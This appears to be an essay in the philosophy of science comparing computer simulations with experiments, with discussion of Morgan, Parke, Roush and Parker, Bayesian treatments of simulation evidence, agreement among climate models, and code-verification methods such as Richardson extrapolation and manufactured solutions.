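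Dardashti and colleagues compare the rubidium gas with the iron in the diamond anvil, since both stand in for something out of reach. Crowther and colleagues agree that the difference between analogue and ordinary experiments does not lie simply in the material. For an experiment on vortices, the "same kind of system" may include air, water and liquid helium, because the same equation describes them all. In their view, an analogue experiment is different because scientists cannot check whether the target behaves in the same way. But nobody can take a sample of the Earth's core either. The iron is a better stand-in because the geophysicists mainly wanted to know how iron behaves under extreme heat and pressure, and their samples were iron under those conditions. Physicists who doubt Hawking's prediction are unsure what space is like below the Planck length, and the gas contains none of the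 physics they are unsure about.

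## Whether experiments can teach what simulations cannot

A sample of iron in an anvil can behave in a way that no theory of iron predicts. Morgan thinks this gives experiments a further advantage over models, besides the shared materials. A model can surprise the person who built it, because she has not foreseen everything that follows from her assumptions, but in principle she can trace the surprise back to them. An experiment can also confound her with a result that existing theory cannot explain. Jebeile (2017), in *Computer Simulation, Experiment, and Novelty*, gives the example of Wilhelm Röntgen, who was studying cathode rays in 1895 when he noticed a screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus. He had discovered X-rays, which the physics of the time could not explain.

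Morgan's examples come from economics. In laboratory tests, many people choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Experimenters at first suspect that such a pattern comes from the design of the test, so they vary the design. If the pattern persists, they accept it as a real feature of behaviour and look for an explanation. Chamberlin's classroom market similarly led him to doubt that markets even tend towards the equilibrium that theory predicts. Morgan's point about models also applies to simulations, because there too someone has set the rules in advance.

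### A chain of masses that kept its energy to itself

A computation from the early days of simulation is a good test of Morgan's distinction. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, describe a line of up to 64 equal masses joined by springs, with both ends fixed. Mary Tsingou wrote the program and ran it on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos. According to Clark University's *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam problem*, the chain stood for a crystal settling into thermal equilibrium. In one version, each mass obeyed

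d²xᵢ/dt² = (xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

where xᵢ is the distance of mass number i from its resting place. The first bracket describes ordinary springs, which pull harder in exact proportion to how far they are stretched. The second adds a nonlinear force, and α sets its strength. The team kept it to about a tenth of the ordinary force at the largest displacement.

Without the extra force, the chain can vibrate in a fixed set of patterns called modes, like the fundamental note and overtones of a violin string. Each mode keeps its energy for ever. The physicists expected the extra force to pass energy between modes until all had roughly equal shares, as statistical mechanics assumes for a system in equilibrium. In a chain of 32 masses, each share would be about 3 per cent of the total. They wanted to measure how quickly the chain reached this state.

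They started with all the energy in the first mode. At first some of it moved into the second mode and then the third, as expected, but only the first few modes ever exchanged much energy. At one point the second mode had more energy than all the others together, and later the third had the most. The team reported that the first mode eventually regained its original energy to within 1 per cent, though American Scientist (2009) puts the recovered share at 97 per cent.

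An arithmetical error could have produced something odd, as it did in Phillips's atmosphere, so Fermi and colleagues checked that the chain's total energy stayed constant. They also ran some chains without the extra force. They knew how these chains should behave, and the computed results were still accurate to about 1 per cent after 10,000 steps or more. Other physicists suspected that the runs had been too short. In 1972 Tsingou and James Tuck ran the chain for much longer and found that it also returned towards its starting state on far longer time scales.

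The team learned only the consequences of their equations. The near-return follows from Newton's laws and the formula for the springs, and the run could not show whether energy in a real crystal behaves the same way. But they had been wrong about what such equations generally imply, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the belief that any small nonlinear force will soon spread energy evenly. A crystal would have been a worse test of that belief, because its impurities or its exchange of heat with its surroundings could explain an unexpected result.

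The result was also hard to explain. In the early 1960s Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal treated the chain as a continuous line and arrived at an equation that two Dutch physicists had derived in 1895 for waves in a canal. They found that the initial shape breaks up into solitary waves, which they named solitons. These pass through one another and later recombine into almost exactly the initial shape. Physicists could therefore trace the surprise back to the model, as Morgan says people can, but only with a concept that nobody had in 1955. If a result confounds people simply by leaving them without an explanation, this simulation confounded physicists. Morgan's distinction works better as one about which beliefs a result can overturn, since the computation overturned a belief about equations, while X-rays overturned beliefs about what exists in the world.

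### Surprises in flasks and in programs

Parke argues that experiments do not, in general, support stronger inferences than simulations or have a greater capacity to surprise researchers. Parke's main example about inference is a long-running experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, whose group has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one cell, since 1988. In three of the twelve, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold after 10,000 generations. The researchers inferred that the same could happen in wild *E. coli* and in *Salmonella*, a close relative.

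In one of the same flasks, the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter over the next 100, and then levelled off again. The researchers attributed the jump to a rare helpful mutation spreading through the population, and suggested that such mutations might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. The inference to wild bacteria relies on their kinship with the laboratory population, while the inference to fossils relies on similar conditions, such as a constant environment and few helpful mutations, and hardly depends on what the organisms are made of. Parke concludes that we can't judge how good an inference from a study is by whether the study is called an experiment.

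In discussing surprise, Parke distinguishes unexpected behaviour from hidden mechanisms. Physicists trying to make a heavy form of magnesium in 2007 also found aluminium-42, which nobody had thought could exist. Programs can behave unexpectedly too. In Avida, pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for a computer's resources. Some researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested every new mutant separately and deleted those that did better than before. The population kept adapting because some code had evolved that reacted to the test's inputs by performing worse, and so escaped deletion.

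An experiment can reveal a hidden mechanism that existed before the study began. While studying the mottled patterns of maize, Barbara McClintock discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, although geneticists had believed their positions were fixed. For simulations, Parke offers the example of Sugarscape, an agent-based model in which migration and unequal wealth emerge as agents on a grid move to the nearest cell with the most sugar and consume it. Joshua Epstein, who helped create the model, finds it surprising that such simple rules are enough to produce these outcomes.

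Parke allows that experiments may contain one source of surprise that simulations lack, at the level of molecules or atoms, but thinks the general conclusion still holds. The concession is more important than Parke suggests, because it matters whether a surprise comes from the rules people wrote or from the thing they want to know about. The Avida researchers had a false belief about their own program, while McClintock's result overturned a belief about maize, and no geneticist had put the moving genes there. Sugarscape's patterns follow from rules that its programmers entered, so they are a case of what Beisbart calls over-control. Parke is still right that surprise alone does not justify anything, and that good controls often exist to prevent it.

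### Making surprise and novelty less personal

Whether a result surprises someone depends partly on how much she has thought about it beforehand, so surprise is a poor measure of what a method can teach. Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, tries to fix this by focusing on productive surprise, which upsets scientists' expectations in a way that is hard to reconcile with their existing views, so that they make progress by revising those views. Productive surprise comes either from bringing theoretical ideas into contact with new observations, which people usually associate with experiments, or from spelling out different parts of existing knowledge and putting them together, which they usually associate with simulations.

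Currie's case of dinosaur gaits illustrates the second source. Nobody can watch a dinosaur walk, but a simulation can combine the shape of its bones with the biology of muscle and the mechanics of moving bodies. Together these may rule out a way of walking that each allows on its own. The simulation of the chain of masses also fits this description, because it tested an expectation from statistical mechanics against Newton's mechanics. Currie's account explains why such results are worth having without counting them as observations. It also preserves most of Morgan's view, because only the first source can supply a fact that was missing from what scientists already knew.

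Jebeile asks instead when knowledge is new. Some philosophers say that simulations cannot produce new knowledge, because the model's assumptions already contain the results. Jebeile replies that by this standard the discovery of the Higgs boson was not new either, because the standard model of particle physics had predicted it. Experiments would then bring new knowledge only when they contradicted accepted theory, which seldom happens. Jebeile proposes that knowledge is new when someone obtains it for the first time and it adds something relevant to what people already know, which both simulations and experiments can do.

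An example is VirgoHI21, a huge cloud of gas that astronomers first took for a galaxy without stars, although, according to theory, a galaxy of that mass could not be starless. A team simulated another galaxy passing a nearby spiral galaxy at about 1,000 kilometres per second. The encounter pulled out a long tail of gas much like the one in the telescope image, which suggested that the cloud was debris from a near-collision about 750 million years ago. This explanation was new, even though it followed from known physics and an assumed encounter.

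Jebeile's proposal captures how scientists normally use the word "new", but it does not handle the Higgs boson any better. Jebeile also says that an experimental result is not new if scientists have already predicted it from a highly confirmed theory, and the boson fits that description. Physicists still learned something when they found it, because the prediction could have been false. Jebeile's treatment of refutation deals with this better. If no simulated encounter had produced the tail of gas, the telescope image would have been the evidence against the theory. Jebeile concludes that only experiments and observations can refute a theory of the world, or provide new knowledge where scientists have no theory.

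### Roush's comparison

Roush defends the superiority of experiment that Parke rejects, but for a much narrower comparison. The experiment and the simulation must address the same question, and it must be a definite question about the actual world, such as what path a particular hurricane will take. (The chain of masses falls outside the claim if we read it as a question about equations.) The two investigators must have the same background knowledge, enough skill for their tasks, and whatever equipment they need. With all this equal, Roush holds that the experiment is superior when two conditions are met:

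1. The answer depends on a feature of the world that is unknown, and the experimenter does not need to know it in order to know that her experiment answers the question.
2. Her sample is of the same kind as the target, and being of that kind is a good reason to expect the two to share the unknown feature.

Roush's main example is the work of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who fired alpha particles at thin gold foil in 1909. Physicists knew that atoms contain light, negative electrons and enough positive charge to balance them, but they did not know where in the atom the positive charge was. J. J. Thomson's model spread it evenly through the atom.

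Imagine a programmer in 1909 with a modern computer and the same knowledge. To compute where the particles go, she has to put the positive charge somewhere. If she spreads it evenly through a ball of radius R, an alpha particle heading straight for the centre needs an energy of

E = (3/2) × 2Ze²/(4πε₀R)

to get there, where Z is the number of positive charges (79 for gold), e is the size of the electron's charge and ε₀ is the electric constant. If R is the size of a gold atom as we now know it, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, this comes to 2,400 electronvolts. A typical alpha particle has about 5 million, so it flies through almost undisturbed. If R is 10⁻¹⁴ metres, the particle would need 34 million electronvolts, and it bounces back. The programmer can run both versions, but this only tells her what each assumption implies, which Thomson and Ernest Rutherford worked out on paper.

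Geiger and Marsden did not have to specify how charge was distributed in their gold, as they would have in a simulation. They saw a few alpha particles come almost straight back, though they did not immediately know why. In 1911 Rutherford explained the scattering by a tiny nucleus, but Roush points out that physicists did not consider the result decisive. Thomson's model could also have explained it if atoms were extremely small, and nobody had yet measured their radius.

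The same reasoning covers factors that nobody has thought of. A programmer leaves such a factor out of her simulation, so her output is the same as if it did not exist, whereas an experimenter cannot leave it out of the gold. An unknown factor can also mislead the experimenter if it is present in the laboratory but not in the target. Roush replies that this limits how far the experimenter can extend her result, but does not supply the answer the programmer lacked. The argument doesn't depend on unknown factors, since physicists in 1909 were aware that they did not know where the positive charge was.

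Roush uses Guala's term "blackboxing" for the experimenter's freedom to leave the unknown feature alone, but rejects Guala's idea that material similarity justifies it. A rubber ball and a rubber tyre are made of the same stuff but behave quite differently. Gold atoms could all have contained the same amount of positive charge and still have differed in how it was arranged. Geiger and Marsden could generalise because gold is a natural kind, whose members share even undiscovered properties (apart from differences between isotopes). Manufactured kinds can also support generalisation. Buyers can learn about a tyre model from a road test of a few tyres, even if the composition of the rubber is a trade secret, because the factory makes them all alike.

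The second condition can be hard to meet. Two human livers may respond differently to the same drug, so researchers may have to choose a narrower kind, such as men of a certain age without hepatitis. They then need evidence that members of this kind share a feature the researchers cannot yet identify. This is easy for gold, but it may take most of the researchers' effort when they study mice or people.

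### Calibration and well-known systems

A defender of simulation can reply that a programmer can account for an unknown factor without understanding it, by calibrating the simulation, as the student did with the drag on her pendulum. Simulations of protein folding use a similar approach. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and when Roush wrote, experimenters could not follow the folding atom by atom. Simulators started with approximate formulas for the forces and compared the computed folding rates and energies with measured ones. The more of these agree, the more reason there is to trust the simulated intermediate shapes, which nobody has seen.

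This reply shows that the programmer's ignorance need not be permanent, and that a well-tested simulation may be almost as trustworthy as an experiment. Roush accepts this but answers that the measurements made the simulation trustworthy. Before those measurements, the simulator could not have answered the question, whereas an experimenter able to watch the protein fold could have. Roush calls simulation "always one step behind" in this sense, even if it often gets results sooner.

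Calibration also helps less when the new question differs from the old one. Suppose air drag grows with the square of the bob's speed, but the student's program makes it proportional to the speed. She calibrates the program on swings from 60 degrees, where the bob loses 1 per cent of its energy per swing. For swings from 10 degrees the program again gives a loss of about 1 per cent, but the real bob loses only about a sixth of that. She would discover this by releasing the real bob from 10 degrees, even if she knew nothing about the law of drag.

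For some questions, simulation is the better choice. Parke mentions chemists who want to know how swapping one atom for another changes the angle of a bond in a familiar molecule. They understand such bonds well enough to compute the answer, and would learn nothing more from a laboratory test, which would cost more. Winsberg gives the similar example of planetary orbits. These cases are consistent with Roush's claim, because either no unknown feature affects the answer, so the first condition fails, or the available experiment uses a poor stand-in, so the second condition fails. But they show that the claim does little to help scientists choose between the studies they can actually carry out, which rarely differ only in method.

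Scientists can also be wrong about whether an unknown feature matters. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws allowed, a discrepancy astronomers now put at 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Even a careful simulation based on Newton's laws would have missed the discrepancy. Le Verrier found it by comparing calculations with observations, without an experiment, so the advantage Roush describes does not require intervention. It comes from studying the target itself, or something of the same kind, instead of a description of it.

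One could object that Roush's conditions make the conclusion almost trivial, because they guarantee that the programmer lacks a premise she needs, and the argument view would predict the same result. But the conditions also identify the questions for which an experiment is irreplaceable, which can affect practical decisions. Since smallpox was eradicated in 1980, people have repeatedly proposed destroying the last official stocks of the virus. Two expert bodies have identified medical research that this would make impossible, because too little is known about the virus to simulate it. Roush concludes only that anyone deciding whether to destroy the stocks should count the loss of experiments that nobody has yet thought of, not that the stocks must be kept.

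## Whether a simulation result is evidence about the world

When a forecast gives 41 degrees for the day after tomorrow, city officials may treat the figure as a reason to expect heat and warn residents. But the figure follows from the measurements and equations already in the program, and no new measurements were added during the run. If the inputs already implied the result, it is not obvious how the result can support a claim about the world.

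The strictest view is that a simulation result cannot be evidence about the world. Parker (2020) explains in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* that, on this view, a result is a prediction, like one that a theorist derives by hand. Scientists observe the world to find evidence for their predictions, so a prediction needs evidence and does not provide it. Arnold comes close to this position by separating simulations sharply from empirical methods. Treating simulation results as evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. Forecasters who start a simulation with this morning's pressure readings cannot cite both the readings and the forecast as independent reasons to expect a hot day.

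Parker concedes that simulation models contain no information about the world beyond what is implicit in their assumptions, but argues that their results can still be evidence.

### Evidence that other evidence exists

Philosophers disagree about what evidence is, so Parker uses two different accounts. On the first, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if the fact is likely when the hypothesis is true and unlikely when it is false. A group of unusual symptoms can therefore be evidence of a disease even if no doctor ever discovers the disease. On the second account, which is Bayesian, a fact is evidence for a particular person if learning it should raise the probability she assigns to the hypothesis, given everything else she knows. The same symptoms may then be evidence for a doctor who knows about the disease but not for a patient who has never heard of it.

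Simulation results can count as evidence on both accounts. Suppose a forecasting system almost always predicts the next day's temperature in a city to within a few degrees. A forecast of 22 degrees is then a good indication that tomorrow's temperature will be close to 22. A non-scientist who has seen the system's record on a website should also become more confident of this. But the record has to cover the kind of question being asked. A system may be reliable for tomorrow's highest temperature at Heathrow airport and much less reliable for the highest temperatures at all the major airports in Europe over the next five years.

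Parker classifies such results as higher-order evidence, or evidence about other evidence. Drops of water on a window bear directly on whether it is raining. But when a pathologist tells a patient that his tumour is benign, the patient learns that there is medical evidence for this, which he may never have seen and might not understand. If the pathologist is reliable, the patient also has good reason to believe the tumour is benign. People can use a forecast in place of weather readings in the same way.

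Parker admits that the line between direct and higher-order evidence is not sharp. A bathroom scale's reading of 60 kilograms seems to be direct evidence of someone's weight, but it is also evidence that a plate inside the scale has moved, and that movement is evidence of the weight. One response is to reserve the term "higher-order" for the results of inference, such as the pathologist's opinion. That fits simulations well if running one amounts to making an inference.

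The comparison with the pathologist also addresses the worry about counting evidence twice. A second doctor who has the laboratory report should not count the pathologist's opinion as a separate finding. Likewise, the forecast shows forecasters who have the pressure readings what those readings imply, but it gives Jane, who doesn't have them, a new reason to believe what it predicts.

### Who can learn something new

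Parker applies a stricter standard for new knowledge than Jebeile does. For Parker, knowledge is genuinely new to a person only if what they knew before did not warrant it, and what they knew warrants everything that follows from it by logic or mathematics. A man who knows his height (1.8 metres), his weight (75.5 kilograms) and the formula for body mass index learns nothing genuinely new when he calculates that his index is 23.3. The result may be psychologically new to him, and Beisbart counted the answer to a long sum as new in this sense.

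Some scientists can meet even this standard. Parker imagines Sam, a meteorologist who helps a city issue heat warnings. Sam understands the general physics behind forecasts and has checked the forecasting system's record. But he did not build the system, lacks the specialist knowledge behind the way it models clouds, and may not have seen the latest weather readings. When the system predicts 41 degrees, he can learn something that did not follow from what he already knew.

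Many scientists who use large simulations are in a similar position, because the models combine the work of specialists in several fields. In the extreme case, no single scientist's knowledge implies the result, so everyone in the field can learn something new from it. Only an imaginary person who had the whole community's knowledge and could combine it would learn nothing new in this sense.

Parker is right that we can't say whether simulations give new knowledge until we say whose knowledge we mean. But Parker accepts that the analysis also covers pencil-and-paper results, so the computer is not essential, though it can combine more information than a person could work through. Parker also thinks that scientists may only rarely gain knowledge from simulations at present, because they are often unsure how reliable their models are, but that simulations may quite often give them weaker support.

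### How much one result should change a belief

A small calculation shows how the support depends on the model's reliability. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent and runs a simulation that will come out either for it or against it. She thinks the model is adequate on this question with probability 0.8, in which case its output is correct. Otherwise the output has nothing to do with the truth and is no better than a coin toss. The probability of a favourable output is then

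0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if the hypothesis is true

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if the hypothesis is false

By Bayes's rule, a favourable output raises the probability of the hypothesis to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the model is adequate with probability 0.4, the two figures become 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability of the hypothesis rises only to 70 per cent. Its initial probability also matters. If that had been 1 per cent, even the better model would have raised it only to about 8 per cent.

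Running the same program again with the same starting values adds no evidence about the world, because the scientist already knows what it will print, whether or not the model is adequate. (This ignores hardware faults, which a second run might reveal.) A second thermometer reading can add evidence, because the thermometer responds to the room again.

The favourable output also leaves the probability that the model is adequate at 0.8. She began with no view either way about the hypothesis, so an adequate model and an inadequate one were equally likely to produce a favourable output. If she later observes that the hypothesis is true, the probability that the model is adequate rises to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If she observes that it is false, the probability falls to zero, because an adequate model would have given the right answer. The run therefore gave her evidence for the hypothesis, but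 only the observation could refute the model.

A surprising output can make a scientist doubt her model before she observes anything more. If she was 90 per cent sure of a hypothesis and the output went against it, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent in the hypothesis and 44 per cent in the model. But her evidence against the model is whatever had made her so sure of the hypothesis, and that did not come from the run. The same is true of Beisbart's cosmologist, who rejected an assumption about the early universe.

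### What a perfect reasoner would already know

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical and mathematical consequences of what she believes. If one statement implies another, for example, she must give the second at least as high a probability as the first. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. A logically omniscient scientist who knew the program and its starting values would be certain of the output before running it, so seeing the output could not change her mind about anything.

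This problem arises for people who know the assumptions but cannot see what follows from them. Jane and Sam do not face it. They do not know everything that went into the forecast, so even a perfect reasoner in their place would have to look at it.

Parker's example is Sarah, an astrophysicist whose work resembles a 2016 study by Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown. Sarah wants to explain why an orbital quantity, f, tends to be close to zero for the icy bodies beyond Neptune. She suspects that an undiscovered planet is pulling on them. She can write down Newtonian equations for this but cannot solve them, so she simulates many possible planets on a computer, with a few dozen runs for each from different starting conditions. For a planet with a particular mass and orbit, many runs give values of f near zero.

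Sarah was already confident that her equations describe such systems well enough. From the runs she learns what the equations imply, and therefore what a planet of this kind would do. By Parker's standard this knowledge is only psychologically new, but she has clearly made progress, and ordinary probability theory cannot account for it.

Treatments of limited reasoners make room by dropping the demand that she know every consequence. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed treating a statement such as "these equations imply that f is near zero" as a claim with its own probability, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 until someone works out the answer. Suppose Sarah is 95 per cent sure that her equations are accurate enough, and at first sees an even chance that they imply small values of f. If the equations are not accurate enough, she thinks the planet's effect could equally well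 go either way. Before the runs, she therefore gives a probability of 50 per cent to the claim that such a planet would keep f near zero. If the runs convince her that the equations do imply it, the probability becomes

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

The arithmetic is the same as before, with a more trustworthy model, except that Sarah has learned a mathematical fact about her equations. Parker describes the change in Sarah's confidence as a correction that brings it into line with what she already accepted, not as an update by Bayes's rule. On either description, the support comes from the evidence for the equations, which includes a long record of observed planetary motions.

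Sarah may also want to know whether the planet exists. The simulations suggest that it would explain the values of f, which should count as evidence that it exists. But she knew those values before she started, so she gives them a probability of almost 1, and by the ordinary rule they can hardly raise the probability of anything else. This problem, known as the problem of old evidence, also arises for Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the discrepancy in the orbit for more than fifty years.

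One proposed solution is to ask how much the old fact would have supported the hypothesis if Sarah had not yet known it. Another is to count as new evidence her discovery that the hypothesis implies the fact. Under either solution, Sarah's runs can make the planet's existence more credible, but they can't replace the telescope observations that the planet is supposed to explain.

### When several models agree

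Scientists often run several models and become more confident when the results agree. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the models could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two models each have a 0.8 probability of being adequate, and a hypothesis has a prior probability of 50 per cent. If an adequate model is always right and an inadequate one is right half the time, each model is right with probability 0.9. If their faults are also independent, the probability that both outputs favour the hypothesis is 0.9², or 0.81, when it is true and 0.1², or 0.01, when it is false. Two favourable outputs therefore raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.81/0.82, or about 99 per cent.

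Now suppose that the only possible fault is in code that both models share, and that this fault would make them give the same arbitrary answer. Once the scientist has seen the first output, she can predict the second with certainty, so the probability of the hypothesis stays at 90 per cent, just as if she had rerun the first program.

Real models are more likely to share some of their possible faults than all or none. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the shared code is faulty. If it is sound, each model's own code is still faulty with probability 1/9, independently of the other's, which keeps each model adequate with probability 0.8. The probability of two favourable outputs is then

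0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (17/18)² = 0.853 if the hypothesis is true

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (1/18)² = 0.053 if the hypothesis is false

This gives the hypothesis a probability of 94 per cent. Adding more models of the same kind does not help. If ten of them all agree, the probability is slightly lower, at 92 per cent, because complete agreement makes a shared fault more likely. Independent faults would probably have made at least one of the ten disagree.

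Climate science is the main real case of researchers relying on agreement between models. Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and researchers analyse the results as a set. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) found in *What Does It Mean When Climate Models Agree?* that modellers often cited agreement as a reason for confidence, although the field had no systematic way of assessing whether the models were independent.

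Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) examines what scientists can infer from agreement among models. In Parker's sense, models agree on a hypothesis if each model's output implies it. For example, if every model gives a warming of between 1.2 and 1.4 degrees, they agree that the warming will be between 1 and 1.5 degrees. Parker considers three things that agreement might show: that the hypothesis is likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. Agreement among all the models would show that the hypothesis is likely to be true if scientists had good reason to think that at least one of them was right on the question. But Parker concludes that none of the three follows from agreement among the climate models of the time.

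Parker's reasons are that the models leave out some processes that may matter and often simplify others in the same doubtful ways, and that when one model is inaccurate, others tend to be too. Parker concludes that the value of the results as evidence is largely unknown, not that they count against a hypothesis. This conclusion covers only "interesting" hypotheses about future change, meaning those that scientists want to investigate and do not already consider very likely or very unlikely. It is therefore no reason to doubt that greenhouse gases warm the planet.

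Later research has shown how much the models have in common. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and sorted them into 12 main families. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the three largest families make up about 70 per cent of the models in CMIP's sixth phase, compared with 52 per cent in the fifth. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, report, for example, that a British model and a Norwegian one use the same ocean model. These two also share a method for calculating radiation in cloudy air with several American models and a Canadian one.

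Climate models that share code tend to produce similar results. Boé (2018), in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections*, found that the more components two models share, the closer their results are, and that sharing even one component usually makes them visibly closer. Brands, in *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation simulated by the CMIP*, found that models with similar atmospheric components often make similar errors. Kuma and colleagues recalculated the average climate sensitivity, roughly how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles, so that large families of related models no longer dominated. This lowered the average for CMIP's sixth phase by about a quarter of a degree.

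Models from the same family still differ from one another. The two largest families each show a wide range of climate sensitivities, partly because modelling centres tune the same components differently. Agreement within a family is therefore stronger evidence than a rerun of one program, though weaker than agreement among independent models.

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that philosophers have made too much of the faults that models share. Leaving out a process makes a model less precise, but it rarely makes the model worse than a coin toss at answering a yes-or-no question. Dethier imagines ten weak models, each only 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would favour the hypothesis by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Dethier then supposes that the agreement is five times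 easier to explain if the hypothesis is false, which reduces this to about 12 to 1. The agreement would still raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50 per cent to about 92 per cent.

The example shows that agreement among flawed and related models can still be strong evidence. But the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the figure of five. If the ten models were copies of one program, the correct figure would be 1.5⁹, or about 38, and the odds would fall to 1.5 to 1, the same as for a single model. The family histories suggest that climate models are less dependent than that, but they do not give the correct figure. Katzenberger and colleagues report that researchers have not even agreed on a definition of model independence. Dethier gives good reason to think agreement provides some support, but Parker's doubt about how much is still reasonable.

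Dethier thinks the more serious problem is the kind of question climate scientists ask. If every model's estimate of climate sensitivity falls between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, every estimate also falls between 1 and 5 degrees, and between −100 and 100. Agreement among the models can help decide whether the true value is inside a given range, but it cannot show which of several overlapping ranges to prefer.

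In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. He knew roughly how large an error each method could make, so he could use their agreement to settle on the one range of values consistent with all of them. Climate modellers do not know the limits of their models' errors well enough to do this. Dethier suggests that they should instead use statistical methods that consider how the results are spread within a range, not only whether they agree.

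## How results are checked when the right answer is unknown

A simulation can go wrong because the programmer mistyped something, the grid is too coarse, or the equations leave out something important. Engineers check for these faults separately. Code verification checks that the program carries out the intended calculation. Solution verification estimates how far the output of a particular run is from the true solution of the model's equations. Validation checks that the model is good enough for its intended purpose. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, credit these procedures with making simulations more credible in fields where mistakes can have very serious consequences, such as nuclear reactor safety and the underground storage of nuclear waste.

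People mostly run simulations because they don't have the right answer, so they usually can't check the output against an analytic solution or a measurement. A forecast of the temperature for the day after tomorrow, for example, can't be compared with a measurement when it is made. Exact solutions to complicated equations are rare, and Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, points out that they often involve large simplifications. For instance, when a fluid fills the gap between two parallel plates and one plate slides, the fluid's speed changes evenly from one plate to the other. The viscous diffusion term is then zero, so a program could have the wrong viscosity and still match the exact solution.

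### Estimating an error without knowing the answer

Modellers can often estimate the error from discretisation by running the program again with smaller steps. Take the equation

dy/dt = −y

with y = 1 at the start. It describes anything that shrinks in proportion to its size, such as the amount of a radioactive substance. The student can solve it with the simple rule she first used for the pendulum, known as Euler's method. With ten steps of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 0.9. Using 10, 20 and 40 steps, she gets these values at t = 1:

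| Steps | Computed y | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3487 | |
| 20 | 0.3585 | 0.0098 |
| 40 | 0.3632 | 0.0047 |

The second change is about half the first, as expected if the error shrinks in proportion to the step. In that case, going from 20 to 40 steps removed half the error, and the remaining error is about the size of that last change. Adding the last change to the last value gives 0.3680, if she keeps an extra digit while calculating. She did not need the exact answer, 0.3679, to make this estimate.

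Other methods improve faster as the steps get shorter. If the error is proportional to the step raised to the power p, halving the step twice gives

p = ln(first change / second change) / ln 2

and the estimate of the exact answer is the finest result plus the last change divided by 2ᵖ − 1. Here p comes out at 1.05, close to the value of 1 that mathematicians can prove for Euler's method. This procedure is called Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it to calculate the stresses in a masonry dam by hand.

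Roy warns against reporting the difference between two runs as the error. A difference of 5 per cent can mean an error of about 0.7 per cent or about 9 per cent, depending on the method and how much the grid is refined. In Roy's simulation of air flowing past a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound, the estimated error in surface heating where the flow was smooth was as high as 8 per cent on a grid of 40 by 40 cells and about 0.5 per cent on one of 160 by 160. The errors shrank at the expected rate except where the flow turned turbulent, which broke the method's assumption that the solution has no sudden jumps. The true error is as likely to be larger than the estimate as smaller, so engineers often multiply the estimate by a safety factor.

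A convergence test shows only that the output is close to a solution of the equation. If y stood for the size of a bacterial colony that was growing, the student's figures would converge just as well. The test can also miss a programming mistake. Suppose she types 0.9 where the program should multiply y by 1, so that it solves dy/dt = −0.9y. She gets 0.3894, 0.3982 and 0.4024. The changes still halve, and the extrapolated answer is 0.4067, which is very close to the solution of the wrong equation.

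To catch such mistakes, programmers need a problem with a known answer, and they can make one up. In the method of manufactured solutions, the programmer chooses the answer first and then changes the equation to fit it. If the student chooses y = 1 + sin t, then dy/dt is cos t, and she can make the equation true by adding a term:

dy/dt = −y + 1 + sin t + cos t

As the steps get shorter, a correct program must approach 1 + sin 1, or 1.8415, at t = 1. The program with the typing mistake approaches 1.9419 instead. This check works even for equations nobody can solve, because putting a chosen formula into an equation is much easier than finding a formula that satisfies it.

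The made-up answer need not be physically realistic, but it must exercise every part of the program. A straight line, such as y = 1 + t, would be a poor test of Euler's method, which reproduces it exactly at any step size. Roy reports a test of two programs for supersonic flow on five grids, from 9 by 9 points to 129 by 129. In both programs, the error fell with the square of the grid spacing, as it should have. Philosophers have paid less attention to such tests than to errors in models and mathematics, according to *Formal verification, scientific code, and the epistemological heterogeneity of computational science*.

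### Why a good fit does not prove a model right

Refining a model's grid does not show whether water under a nuclear waste site moves as the model predicts. In the early 1990s, American officials were using such models to assess a proposed site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and scientists often described their models as verified or validated. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They used both words more strictly than engineers now do. They took verification to mean showing that a model is true. They also rejected official definitions of validation, such as the US Department of Energy's, which required showing that a model reflects how the real world behaves.

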